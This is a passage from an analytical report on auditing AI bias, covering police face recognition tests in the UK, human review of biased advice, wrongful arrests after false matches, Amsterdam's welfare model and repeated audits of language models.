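White men would still be the largest group among the people wrongly listed. But the share of Asian men would be nearly four times as high among those wrongly listed as among the people searched for, and the share of Black women about nine times as high. The mismatch would probably be smaller with the real database, which presumably contains more White men than the balanced one used in the test. The National Physical Laboratory concluded that the choice of whom to search for can affect the candidate lists more than the software's bias does.

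### Police raised the threshold, then lowered it

The police knew about the bias for over a year before the public did. According to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the laboratory's findings reached police chiefs in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The council's documents show that the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

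This large loss of leads doesn't show how many suspects the police failed to identify, because a search counts as producing a possible match when it returns anyone, including a stranger. Some of the lost leads were certainly wrong, since the change was meant to remove wrong matches. Others were probably right, especially where the probe image was poor. In the laboratory's test, moving from 0.80 to 0.90 removed every false positive and lost about 7% of true matches, but that test used good photographs. The forces could have found out how many suspects they missed by rerunning the searches at both settings for old cases in which they had confirmed the suspect's identity.

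The Home Office and the police council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) gives the true positive rate at the police's operational setting as over 99%. In the laboratory's results, the overall rate was 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and lower at every stricter setting, so the police are probably searching at about 0.80 or below. At those settings, Black women had a false positive rate of about 10% or more, even against the small test database.

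The Home Office described the problem more mildly, as one that arises "in a limited set of circumstances". It stressed that a trained user and an investigating officer have to check every possible match, though the value of this safeguard depends on how well they check. In response to the findings, the police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office bought new software and asked the police inspectorate to carry out an inspection.

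### The replacement software

The new software comes from the company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test of it with the same photographs. Idemia's software uses a different scale for its scores. Apart from a pair of identical twins, whom the laboratory left out of this comparison, no two different people scored above 3,051, and no two photographs of the same person scored below 3,981. At any threshold between those numbers, the software found everyone it should have and nobody else, so no group had more errors than another.

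Outside that range, the groups separate again. With a threshold strict enough to miss 5% of true matches, the software found 90.2% of Black women and 98.3% of Asian men. With more lenient settings it returned strangers, though more evenly than Cognitec's software did. This table compares the two at settings where their overall false positive rates were similar:

| Group | Cognitec (2.7% overall) | Idemia (2.0% overall) |
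|---|---|---|
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.9% |

The differences between groups in the Idemia column are small enough to be due to chance. This is better evidence of an improvement than the perfect score, which came partly from the test being too easy for the new software. With security camera footage, scores for the right person will fall, and in a database of millions the best-scoring stranger will score higher. The gap between 3,051 and 3,981 could then narrow or close, and the choice of threshold would matter again.

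A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new software "has no statistically significant bias". The ministry's written summary more accurately says that police can use the software at settings without significant differences. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to try the software in police work early in 2026, and it expected the inspection to begin by the end of March. Those plans don't show whether forces have since switched to the software or what the inspectors found.

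### What US government tests show across vendors

A police force choosing software can compare products using a benchmark from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to which companies around the world submit their algorithms. In a 2019 study, NIST tested 189 algorithms for demographic differences. When the algorithms compared pairs of photographs, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Some algorithms showed much smaller differences, so the choice of vendor matters.

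Essex Police relied partly on this benchmark when it chose its live face recognition system, which it bought from Digital Barriers and which runs on Corsight's software. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), the force's own review of the system, reports figures from July 2022 that Corsight supplied. NIST had set a threshold at which the software wrongly matched 10 in 10,000 pairs of different White men. At the same threshold it wrongly matched 11 in 10,000 pairs of Black women, 7 of Black men and 5 of White women. Jennings subtracts the lowest rate from the highest to get a "bias differential" of 6 in 10,000, which was the smallest of any algorithm submitted at the time.

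These are good results, but they describe one old version of one company's software, at a threshold too loose for police use. If 1 in 1,000 comparisons gives a false match and a watchlist holds 2,000 people, each passer-by will trigger two false alerts on average. Live systems need a far stricter threshold, and the differences between groups may not be the same there. Subtracting one group's error rate from another's also makes the difference look negligible when errors are rare. The rate for Black women was 2.2 times that for White women.

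Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* argues more broadly that such benchmarks are good for tracking progress but poor at predicting how a system performs in real conditions. Results from one product also don't transfer to another. Essex Police once justified its choice of threshold with a figure of 0.6, but Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* explains that this figure came from a test of another company's software. Similarity scores have no common scale, so the figure didn't apply to Essex's own system.

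### Two tests of the cameras in Essex

Essex Police later commissioned two tests of its own system. In February 2025, researchers from the University of Cambridge sent 188 actors past working police vans in Chelmsford. The second test was the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). For this, the laboratory ran Corsight's software on video from 2022, in which the same 401 people as before had walked through crowds in London and Cardiff, usually ten times each. Both tests covered the threshold that Essex uses, 55 on Corsight's scale:

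| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| People taking part | 188 | 401 |
| Share of watchlist people recognised | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Black rate minus White rate | about 10 points | 3.2 points |
| Statistically significant | yes | no |
| False alerts | 6 | 7 |

In both tests the system recognised Black people more often than White people, the opposite of what many people expect of face recognition. Wilding and Booth mention in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that this may be because Corsight trained the software too heavily on Black faces, but neither test examined the cause.

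The bigger puzzle is why the system recognised half of the people it was looking for in one test and nearly nine in ten in the other. Test conditions probably explain much of the difference. The laboratory used video from bright summer days and good-quality watchlist photographs taken on the same day as the walks, and it had asked people not to look down at their phones as they approached the cameras. Even so, the system's recognition rate in that test varied from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus, a wider range than the differences between racial groups. The software may also have changed between the two tests, since Corsight adjusted it after the Cambridge results. An advisory group, the Data Ethics Committee (2025), told the police not to ignore either study and suggested asking both teams together why their results differed. Essex Police's public explanation,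 *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), describes how the force weighed the two studies but doesn't explain the difference.

When a system recognises nearly everyone, it can't recognise one group much more often than another. A lower recognition rate allows a larger gap, so differences between groups may be greater on an ordinary winter street than in the laboratory's results.

### How much the samples can show

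The laboratory's finding of no significant difference is weaker than it sounds. Its standard errors imply that, with 111 Black and 168 White participants, the test could reliably detect a gap between the two groups only if it was about 6 percentage points or more. The largest gap was between Black men, at 94.3%, and White men, at 86.5%. The laboratory tested all six combinations of race and sex together and got a result that chance could easily explain (p = 0.15). Comparing Black men directly with White men gives:

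z = (94.3 − 86.5) ÷ √(1.4² + 2.1²) = 7.8 ÷ 2.5, or about 3.1

On its own, a value that high would be strong evidence of a real difference. It is weaker evidence here because these were the highest and lowest of six groups, and picking the extremes after seeing the results makes a large gap more likely. Some of the apparent effect of race may also be an effect of location, because more Black participants took part on the day at Piccadilly Circus when the cameras worked best.

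The Cambridge result has a different weakness, which is that it relies on repeated observations of the same people. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* reports that the study had 2,251 observations, 536 of them of Black people. If everyone walked past equally often, those 536 came from only about 45 people. Someone with an easily recognised face will be recognised repeatedly, so 12 walks by one person provide much less evidence than one walk each by 12 people. The laboratory dealt with this by calculating a rate for each person first and then comparing the averages.

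Both tests measured false alerts least reliably, because there were so few. In the Cambridge trial, four of the six involved Black people, who made up 24% of the observations. If race made no difference, four or more of six false alerts would involve Black people about 3% of the time. But this assumes the six alerts were independent, and one person who resembles someone on the watchlist can set off several. In the laboratory's test, all seven false alerts came from three people, two of them Black and one Asian. The Cambridge researchers called their result "suggestive rather than conclusive", which seems right.

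Jennings nevertheless summarises the Cambridge study as finding no disparity in incorrect identification, and Essex Police wrote that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. The laboratory's results at more lenient settings make that conclusion hard to accept. At a threshold of 50, the differences in false alerts between groups became significant. At 40, the false alert rate was 10.2% for Black women and 0.2% for White women. Seven false alerts at a threshold of 55 are too few to show that this pattern disappears there.

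### Fairness to people on a watchlist

The laboratory's test of equal treatment gives most weight to passers-by who are not on the watchlist. A system can pass despite a statistically significant difference in false alerts between groups, as long as the rate for the worst-affected group is below 1 in 1,000, the limit suggested in national police guidance. At a threshold of 45, the system is fair by this standard with a watchlist of 1,800 people, where the expected rate for Black women is about 1 in 2,000, but unfair with a watchlist of 18,000, where it is about 1 in 200. The larger watchlist leads to more false alerts but doesn't make the software any more lopsided between groups.

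This is a defensible way to set priorities, since a wrong alert can lead the police to stop an innocent person. But it largely sets aside the difference that both Essex tests found, which affects people who are on the watchlist. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told Wilding and Booth that an offender who walks past the cameras is more likely to be identified if they are Black, and that this warrants further investigation.

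If a Black person and a White person are wanted for the same offence and walk down the same street, the police are more likely to catch the Black person, and nothing about their conduct explains the difference. This can be unfair even when the system has identified the person correctly and they have no right to escape. The gap also adds to any imbalance in who gets onto a watchlist. The disadvantage is reversed when the police are looking for missing people, because the cameras are less likely to find a White child at risk than a Black one.

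The Cambridge researchers suggested a threshold below 55. This would recognise more people, but the laboratory's figures give reason to doubt that it would make recognition more equal. As the threshold fell from 55 to 40, the gap between Black and White people in correct recognition stayed at 3.2 points, while the gap in false alerts grew from about half a point to nearly seven. But among men alone, the recognition gap shrank from 7.8 points to 4.5.

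The police's chief scientific adviser, Paul Taylor, advised against going below 50 or above 55. He thought 51 was possible, but that 1.7% more identifications were not necessarily worth 0.23% more false alarms. The 0.23% appears to apply to the laboratory's watchlist of 180,000 images. Essex's watchlists average about 2,000, which would reduce the increase to roughly one extra false alarm per 39,000 faces. That is far lower than the figure Taylor considered, though it may still be too high to justify the extra identifications when only a handful of the people who pass the cameras in a day are on the list.

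Essex Police kept the threshold at 55. It had paused its use of the cameras in August 2025 and has given differing accounts of why. In its equality assessment, it linked the pause to both the Cambridge findings and three false alerts in nine days, but in its later explanation it mentioned only the findings. One of those false alerts scored 75, while no false alert in the laboratory's test scored above 61. The watchlist photograph for that alert was a side view of a missing child, and the laboratory's watchlist didn't include that kind of image.

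The cameras returned in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports, citing a company announcement, that the system scanned 353,000 faces over 22 deployments and produced 173 alerts, none of them false. At the laboratory's estimated rate of 1 in 57,000, about six false alerts would be expected. The system may have improved, or the laboratory's estimate may be too high for Essex because it is based on three people in a group whose share of Black participants was much larger than the county's.

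Deployment records can't settle whether a face recognition system misses some groups more often than others, because when it fails to recognise someone on the watchlist, that person walks on and leaves no record. Essex Police checked its past deployments and found no disparity after an alert, intervention or arrest, but that check covered only people the system had already picked out. The force also doesn't routinely record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists, so it can't compare the people who triggered alerts with the people it was looking for. Measuring missed matches requires another trial, with people the testers know walked past the cameras.

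## Checking whether human review removes the bias

The Home Office answered the findings about its face searches by stressing that trained people check every match. Organisations that use AI often say the same when someone finds bias in it, and an auditor can test whether they are right by comparing people's decisions under three conditions:

- With no AI advice, to see how people decide on their own.
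- With neutral advice, to see whether having advice changes anything by itself.
- With advice that favours one group by a known amount.

Human review removes the bias only if people make much the same decisions under biased advice as under the other two conditions. The auditor also records how often people overrule the advice and which group benefits.

### An experiment with biased hiring advice

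*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a University of Washington test of whether human review removes the bias. The paper cites a survey in which only 21% of companies rejected job applicants without human review, so the result matters for most employers that use AI to screen people.

The researchers recruited US adults online and obtained usable data from 528 of them on 1,526 screening tasks. In each task, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with work histories that other people had rated about equally good. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any task in which a participant chose that person, so every remaining selection included two candidates from one racial group and one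 from the other.

Each participant did the first task without advice, then three more in random order, one each with neutral, moderately biased and extremely biased advice. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its preferences. They based the moderate bias on their measurements of real embedding models, and also tested the same bias in reverse. Half of the 16 occupations were well paid, such as construction manager, and half were poorly paid, such as housekeeper.

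This table shows how often participants chose two White candidates instead of one:

| AI advice | Well-paid jobs | Poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Favoured White candidates about 75% of the time | 75% | 70% |
| Always favoured White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Favoured the other group about 75% of the time | 25% | 23% |
| Always favoured the other group | 9% | 14% |

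Without advice, participants showed no significant racial preference, but with biased advice they tended to choose whichever group the AI favoured. When the advice always favoured one group, they went against it in only about 10% of tasks for well-paid jobs and 15% for poorly paid ones. Three of the 16 comparisons between biased advice and no or neutral advice were not statistically significant, and all three involved moderate bias.

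The 90% in the table corresponds to selection rates of about 95% for qualified White candidates and 55% for the others, an impact ratio of 0.58. It isn't the share of chosen candidates who were White, since White candidates could fill at most two of the three places. Even the moderate bias, which came from real models, produces an impact ratio of about 0.71 for well-paid jobs, below the four-fifths mark.

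The study's design probably made people more likely to follow the AI than they would be in some real jobs. The four qualified candidates were nearly equal, so participants had little reason to disagree with the advice, and mistakes had no consequences for them. Most were not experienced recruiters. But employers often have to choose quickly between similar candidates, and a small bias in the advice can then decide who gets an interview.

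### What reduced the effect

Some participants took an implicit association test before screening candidates. They sorted words and pictures, and their speed showed how readily they linked a racial group with high or low status. Participants who took the test first were about 13% more likely to make choices that went against racial stereotypes, such as preferring Black candidates for well-paid jobs.

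The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that companies could include such tests in hiring training. The evidence for this is weak. The order of the tasks had a significant effect overall, but no follow-up comparison between specific groups was significant. The effect was on stereotyping in general, and the researchers report no significant change in how closely people followed the AI.

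Participants' opinions of the advice did not reliably show how much it influenced them. Those who called it unimportant barely changed their choices when an extreme bias matched common stereotypes, but their choices shifted by about 49 percentage points on average when an equally extreme bias went against the stereotypes. This analysis was exploratory, but it gives good reason not to rely on reviewers who say they ignore the AI.

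Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules calling for a human in the loop don't solve this problem. The researchers' experiment supports that view for quick decisions between similar candidates. In other settings, human review has worked better.

### Where human review helped

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, with help from a risk score. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, compared the workers' decisions with what would have happened if the county had simply investigated every child the tool rated as high risk:

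| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (estimated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The workers kept most of the tool's racial gap out of their decisions, although the gap that existed before the tool hardly changed. Relying on the tool alone would also have led to more investigations overall, which can widen a gap measured in percentage points. But the ratio between the two rates was also smaller for the workers, at 1.16 compared with 1.36 for the tool alone. These figures come from a second analysis, which the researchers ran after the county sent them corrected data. The finding about racial gaps held, but the tool was slightly less accurate than the workers in this analysis, after being slightly more accurate in the first.

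De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, also studied this tool, which had shown workers some wrong scores because of a technical fault. Workers overruled many of these errors. The researchers checked whether workers followed the tool more readily for one race than another, and found no difference that would add to existing racial disadvantage.

Grimon and Mills (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Better Together?* because they ran a randomised trial, which covered 4,681 children reported to a child protection agency in Colorado. For about half of the families, chosen at random, teams of about five workers could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of removal to foster care. For the rest, the teams decided without the score.

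Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. That result narrowly missed the usual significance threshold, but a combined measure of harm fell significantly. Without the score, teams investigated Black children with below-median risk about 60 percentage points more often than other children with similar risk, but the rates were similar when teams had the score. The trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23, so the size of this improvement is very uncertain.

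The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that would have conflicted with state law. Grimon and Mills therefore used the 30% of children with the highest scores as an estimate of which ones the algorithm would have chosen. That group included more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers investigated. In this trial, using the score seems to have corrected one bias in the workers' decisions, while the workers prevented others that relying on the score alone would have caused.

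The workers didn't always follow the scores when deciding which children to investigate. The algorithm summarised a family's history but had no access to the new allegation, which the workers heard in full before they looked at the score. They knew the algorithm lacked this information, and their training had included examples in which following the score alone would be a mistake. Participants in the hiring experiment had no comparable information. The settings differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause, but people are probably better at correcting a model when they have relevant information that the model lacks.

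### When reviewers add bias

Decisions can still be unfair when people often overrule the AI. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews evidence that US judges frequently overrule recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. This can widen racial gaps in detention after a court adopts the scores.

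*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people decided pretrial cases with or without a risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap. An audit of the score alone would have missed the bias that came from how people used it.

### How a false face match becomes an arrest

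US wrongful arrests show how human review fails in police work. One of the best documented is that of Robert Dillon, who is suing the police with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation. ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) gives his side of the case:

1. In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him.
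2. Police ran a grainy image from the restaurant's cameras through face recognition software, which included Dillon in its list of possible matches.
3. The investigating officer arranged a photo line-up that included Dillon, and a witness who had not seen the incident picked him out.
4. The officer applied for an arrest warrant in July 2024. The application left out the poor quality of the image, Dillon's denial, and number-plate records indicating that his vehicles had not been in the county around that date. The suspect was supposedly a regular customer, while Dillon lived more than 300 miles away.
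5. Police arrested Dillon the following month and held him overnight. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

The line-up mostly repeated the software's mistake, though it looked like independent confirmation. The software picks people who resemble the suspect. Police then fill the rest of the line-up with people who resemble the person it picked, so an innocent match will usually look more like the suspect than anyone else in the line-up. According to the ACLU, witnesses picked the wrong person from a photo line-up in more than half of the known wrongful arrests.

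Written rules don't reliably prevent this. Jacksonville Beach's policy already described matches as investigative leads, but didn't specify what other evidence officers needed. New York police have more detailed rules, including review by a specialist unit. They still arrested Trevis Williams in 2025 after a false match, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The victim had picked him from a line-up, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she first described.

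Better-trained reviewers may help, but the software tends to make mistakes on faces that people also find difficult. People are generally worse at recognising faces of other races than their own.

### Why the counts of wrongful arrests differ

The Federation of American Scientists counted "at least nine" documented US wrongful arrests involving facial recognition as of March 2026. CBS News reported over a dozen in June (*Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*), and the ACLU cited 15 in a July filing.

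The counts differ partly because two of the ACLU's cases became public only in April and June. Up to 13 were public by the end of March, so the Federation either missed some cases or used a narrower definition. The ACLU's total appears to include Willie Lynch, whom police arrested in 2015. Lynch maintained that the match was false, but couldn't get the records he needed to challenge it. A count limited to cases in which the authorities dropped the charges would exclude him. The ACLU's list omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose case led to the Kentucky ruling, so the actual total is probably at least 16.

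None of these counts can give an error rate, because that would require the number of mistaken arrests, including undiscovered ones, and the number of searches or arrests they came from. Kimberlee Williams's arrest in June 2021 didn't become public until April 2026, so more cases from recent years will probably emerge. People may also never learn that face recognition led the police to them.

The total number of searches is unknown too. New York's police made 2,878 arrests using face recognition in their first five years with it, but nobody has published a check of how many were mistaken. The counts also leave out false matches that officers correctly rejected, so an auditor can't tell from them how often review works. Most of the known victims are Black, which fits the software's higher false match rates for Black people in many tests. But measuring the racial gap in wrongful arrests would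 require the number of searches for each group.

### What the Kentucky judge decided

On 6 November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that police had arrested Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he wasn't at the bank when someone presented the cheque.

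Judge S. Chad Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found good reason to believe that Kilmer wouldn't have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. At this stage, the judge denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which blocks many lawsuits against officials unless they violated clearly established rights.

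At this point in a case, a court assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would justify a claim. The judge therefore hasn't found that Kilmer relied on the match alone, and Kilmer denies wrongdoing. The ruling doesn't stop police from using face recognition to find leads, and it doesn't bind other courts.

### What to record about reviewers

An auditor who wants to know whether review works needs a record of what each reviewer did and why, which neither the pymetrics log nor the Barcelona one provided. A useful record would include:

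- The time spent on each case. At one minute each, the applications for an average pymetrics position would take 40 hours to read, so a recruiter who handled them all in an afternoon can't have given most of them a real review.
- The information on the screen, including the AI's score, any explanation of it, and evidence the AI didn't have. For a face search, this means the original image and the whole candidate list.
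- The reviewer's own decision before seeing the advice, at least for a random sample of cases.
- The final decision, the reason for any disagreement, and the person's group where the organisation can lawfully record it.

The auditor should then calculate the rate of overruling separately for each group and each direction. In this invented example, reviewers overrule the software for 10% of applicants in both groups:

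| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Recommended by the software | 50 | 40 |
| Recommended, but rejected by the reviewer | 2 | 8 |
| Not recommended, but accepted by the reviewer | 8 | 2 |
| Accepted in the end | 56 | 34 |

The impact ratio was 0.80 for the software's decisions and fell to 0.61 after the reviewers changed some of them. An auditor who looked only at how often the reviewers overruled the software overall would conclude that they had treated both groups alike.

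A low rate of overruling is also hard to interpret, because reviewers may be agreeing with the software when it is right. Auditors can include test cases in which they know the advice is wrong, match those cases across groups, and count how many errors reviewers catch for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends using known errors to train reviewers as well. It also says reviewers need clear authority to overrule the AI, and their careers should not suffer if they handle fewer cases as a result.

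These measurements can go out of date even if the software stays the same. One study found that judges in Kentucky changed their decisions after the state introduced a risk tool, then gradually moved back towards their old habits. A test in the first month would have given a misleading picture of how they used the tool later.

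## Repeating the audit when the system changes

An audit describes one version of a system, used on particular people at a particular time. Its result can become wrong when different people start applying, when an organisation moves from test data to live cases, or when a supplier changes the model.

A change in the applicants can alter an audit's result even if the software stays the same. Suppose a hiring program recommends 60% of experienced applicants and 30% of new graduates, regardless of sex. At the time of the audit, half of the men and half of the women are experienced, so the program recommends 45% of each. The employer then runs a campaign to attract female graduates, and soon only 10% of the women who apply have experience. The program now recommends 33% of women and still 45% of men, so the impact ratio has fallen from 1 to 0.73.

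Vadlamani and colleagues add that people may change their behaviour in response to a system, and that the true outcomes an auditor needs can arrive late or never. They want auditors to keep measuring after launch and to estimate the risk that a system has broken a fairness rule. Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that nobody can really establish discrimination until it has happened.

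### Amsterdam's welfare model in development

Amsterdam tested a model for bias before launch and corrected it, but still got a different result on live cases. The city designed the model, Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that probably contained errors, a job caseworkers had done until then. Investigators can ask an applicant for bank statements or visit their home, and more than half of investigations find nothing wrong.

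Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the analysis.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model scored each application on 15 variables, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and sent any application scoring above 0.56 for investigation. The variables did not include nationality, sex or age.

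The city tested the model on more recent applications, from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

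These comparisons use the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. The city chose it because it wanted every group to bear the same burden of needless investigations. Lighthouse Reports calculated other measures for the original model as well:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged ÷ everyone) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
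| False positive rate (wrongly flagged ÷ people who needed no investigation) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Only the last row makes the model look harder on Dutch applicants.

The city corrected the model by reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had deserved investigation and more to those who hadn't, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This weakened the link between nationality and the label. Afterwards, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

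The correction widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, a gap the city hadn't checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal figures for migrants overall could still hide unfair treatment of migrant women.

The city then described the model in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry, claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process does on almost all sensitive characteristics.

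### The pilot on live applications

In 2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation.

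The extra investigations probably occurred because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model trained on such cases will predict too many problems among ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold.

The reversal is harder to explain. Part of the difficulty is that the city's chosen measure depends on the base rate p, here the share of a group whose applications really need investigating:

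false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − p)

The figures in the table imply base rates of about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. If the corrected model wrongly flagged the same share of each group at those base rates, its false positive rate must have been higher for non-Dutch applicants. If those false positive rates then stayed the same while the two groups' live applications were equally likely to need investigating, the model would wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants about 1.3 times as often as Dutch ones. In the pilot, Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged more often, so a change in base rates probably isn't the main cause. The live applicants may have differed from the earlier ones in other ways, or the correction may have been too strong for them.

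Chance may also explain part of the gap. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged about 80 men and 98 women, and z would be 1.4. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, z would be 2.1. The pilot gave the city good reason to stop relying on its earlier result, but it doesn't show precisely how large the new bias was.

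Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city couldn't definitely say that the model wasn't discriminating. The project team wanted more time, perhaps 12 months, to test and refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023 and later told the council that he would have found a pilot with such bias very difficult to justify. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

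The work went back to caseworkers, whom the city had found to be biased. *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Gemeente Amsterdam's 2024 letter to the council, describes a plan to add random checks alongside investigations that start from a suspicion, to find out whether bias plays a role in enforcement. Random checks would also help audit software, because without them nobody learns about errors in the applications the system passes.

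The investigation depended on unusual cooperation. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals. But the city couldn't recreate its split between training and test data, and some results for the corrected model differed from those in its earlier bias report. The register entry now lists Smart Check as out of use, but it still includes the claim of more equal treatment and omits the pilot's findings.

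### Thirteen months of changing language models

Amsterdam built its own model and could decide when to change it, but an organisation that uses a supplier's language model over the internet usually can't. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated the same audit over 13 months to see what happens to the results when the supplier controls the changes.

The models played an experienced venture capitalist. Each received a short pitch for an AI language-learning tool and decided whether to invest and how much, in euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name, pronouns and university changed. The 36 names suggested men and women of six origins. Half of the founders had studied at Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and half at the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology. Pairing each name with each university made 216 profiles. Each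 model assessed every profile 25 times, so a full run took 5,400 calls.

Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 calls in all. Most came from the October round, which used six pitches.

By September 2026, three of the four models from the first round were no longer available in the same way. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411. The hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the access route the audit used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated name, and it received the same prompts as before.

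GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. Cohen's d, which is the gap divided by the spread of the amounts, fell from 0.47 to 0.37. French names had an advantage over White American ones in 2025 (d = 0.30), but it had disappeared by 2026. Tested together, the nine effects that Facchini tracked changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005), but no single change was significant after allowing for the small number of names and the nine comparisons. The university effect had barely changed five weeks later, so random variation is a less likely reason for its earlier fall.

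The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs with the language-learning pitch, across five suppliers. Its size differed between the original models and their successors:

| Supplier | Original: gap | Successor: gap | Original: d | Successor: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
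| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

Whether the bias grew can depend on the unit. Mistral's gap shrank in euros, but its d more than doubled because the new model's amounts varied much less. OpenAI's gap nearly doubled in euros while its d fell slightly.

DeepSeek's bias also changed form. The older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, among funded founders, gave elite ones €30,435 more. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave them only €9,403 more. An auditor who looked only at the amounts for funded founders would have reported a large improvement. Facchini cites a similar case from ride-sharing. After platforms changed what drivers could see in a request, researchers no longer found discrimination in which rides drivers accepted, but they found it in later cancellations.

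The comparisons between models have limits. Only DeepSeek's change in the university effect passed the strictest correction for multiple tests. Facchini tested the two OpenAI models on the same day but not the other pairs, so differences within those pairs could come from the new model or from anything else that changed during the year.

### A changed service or a replaced model

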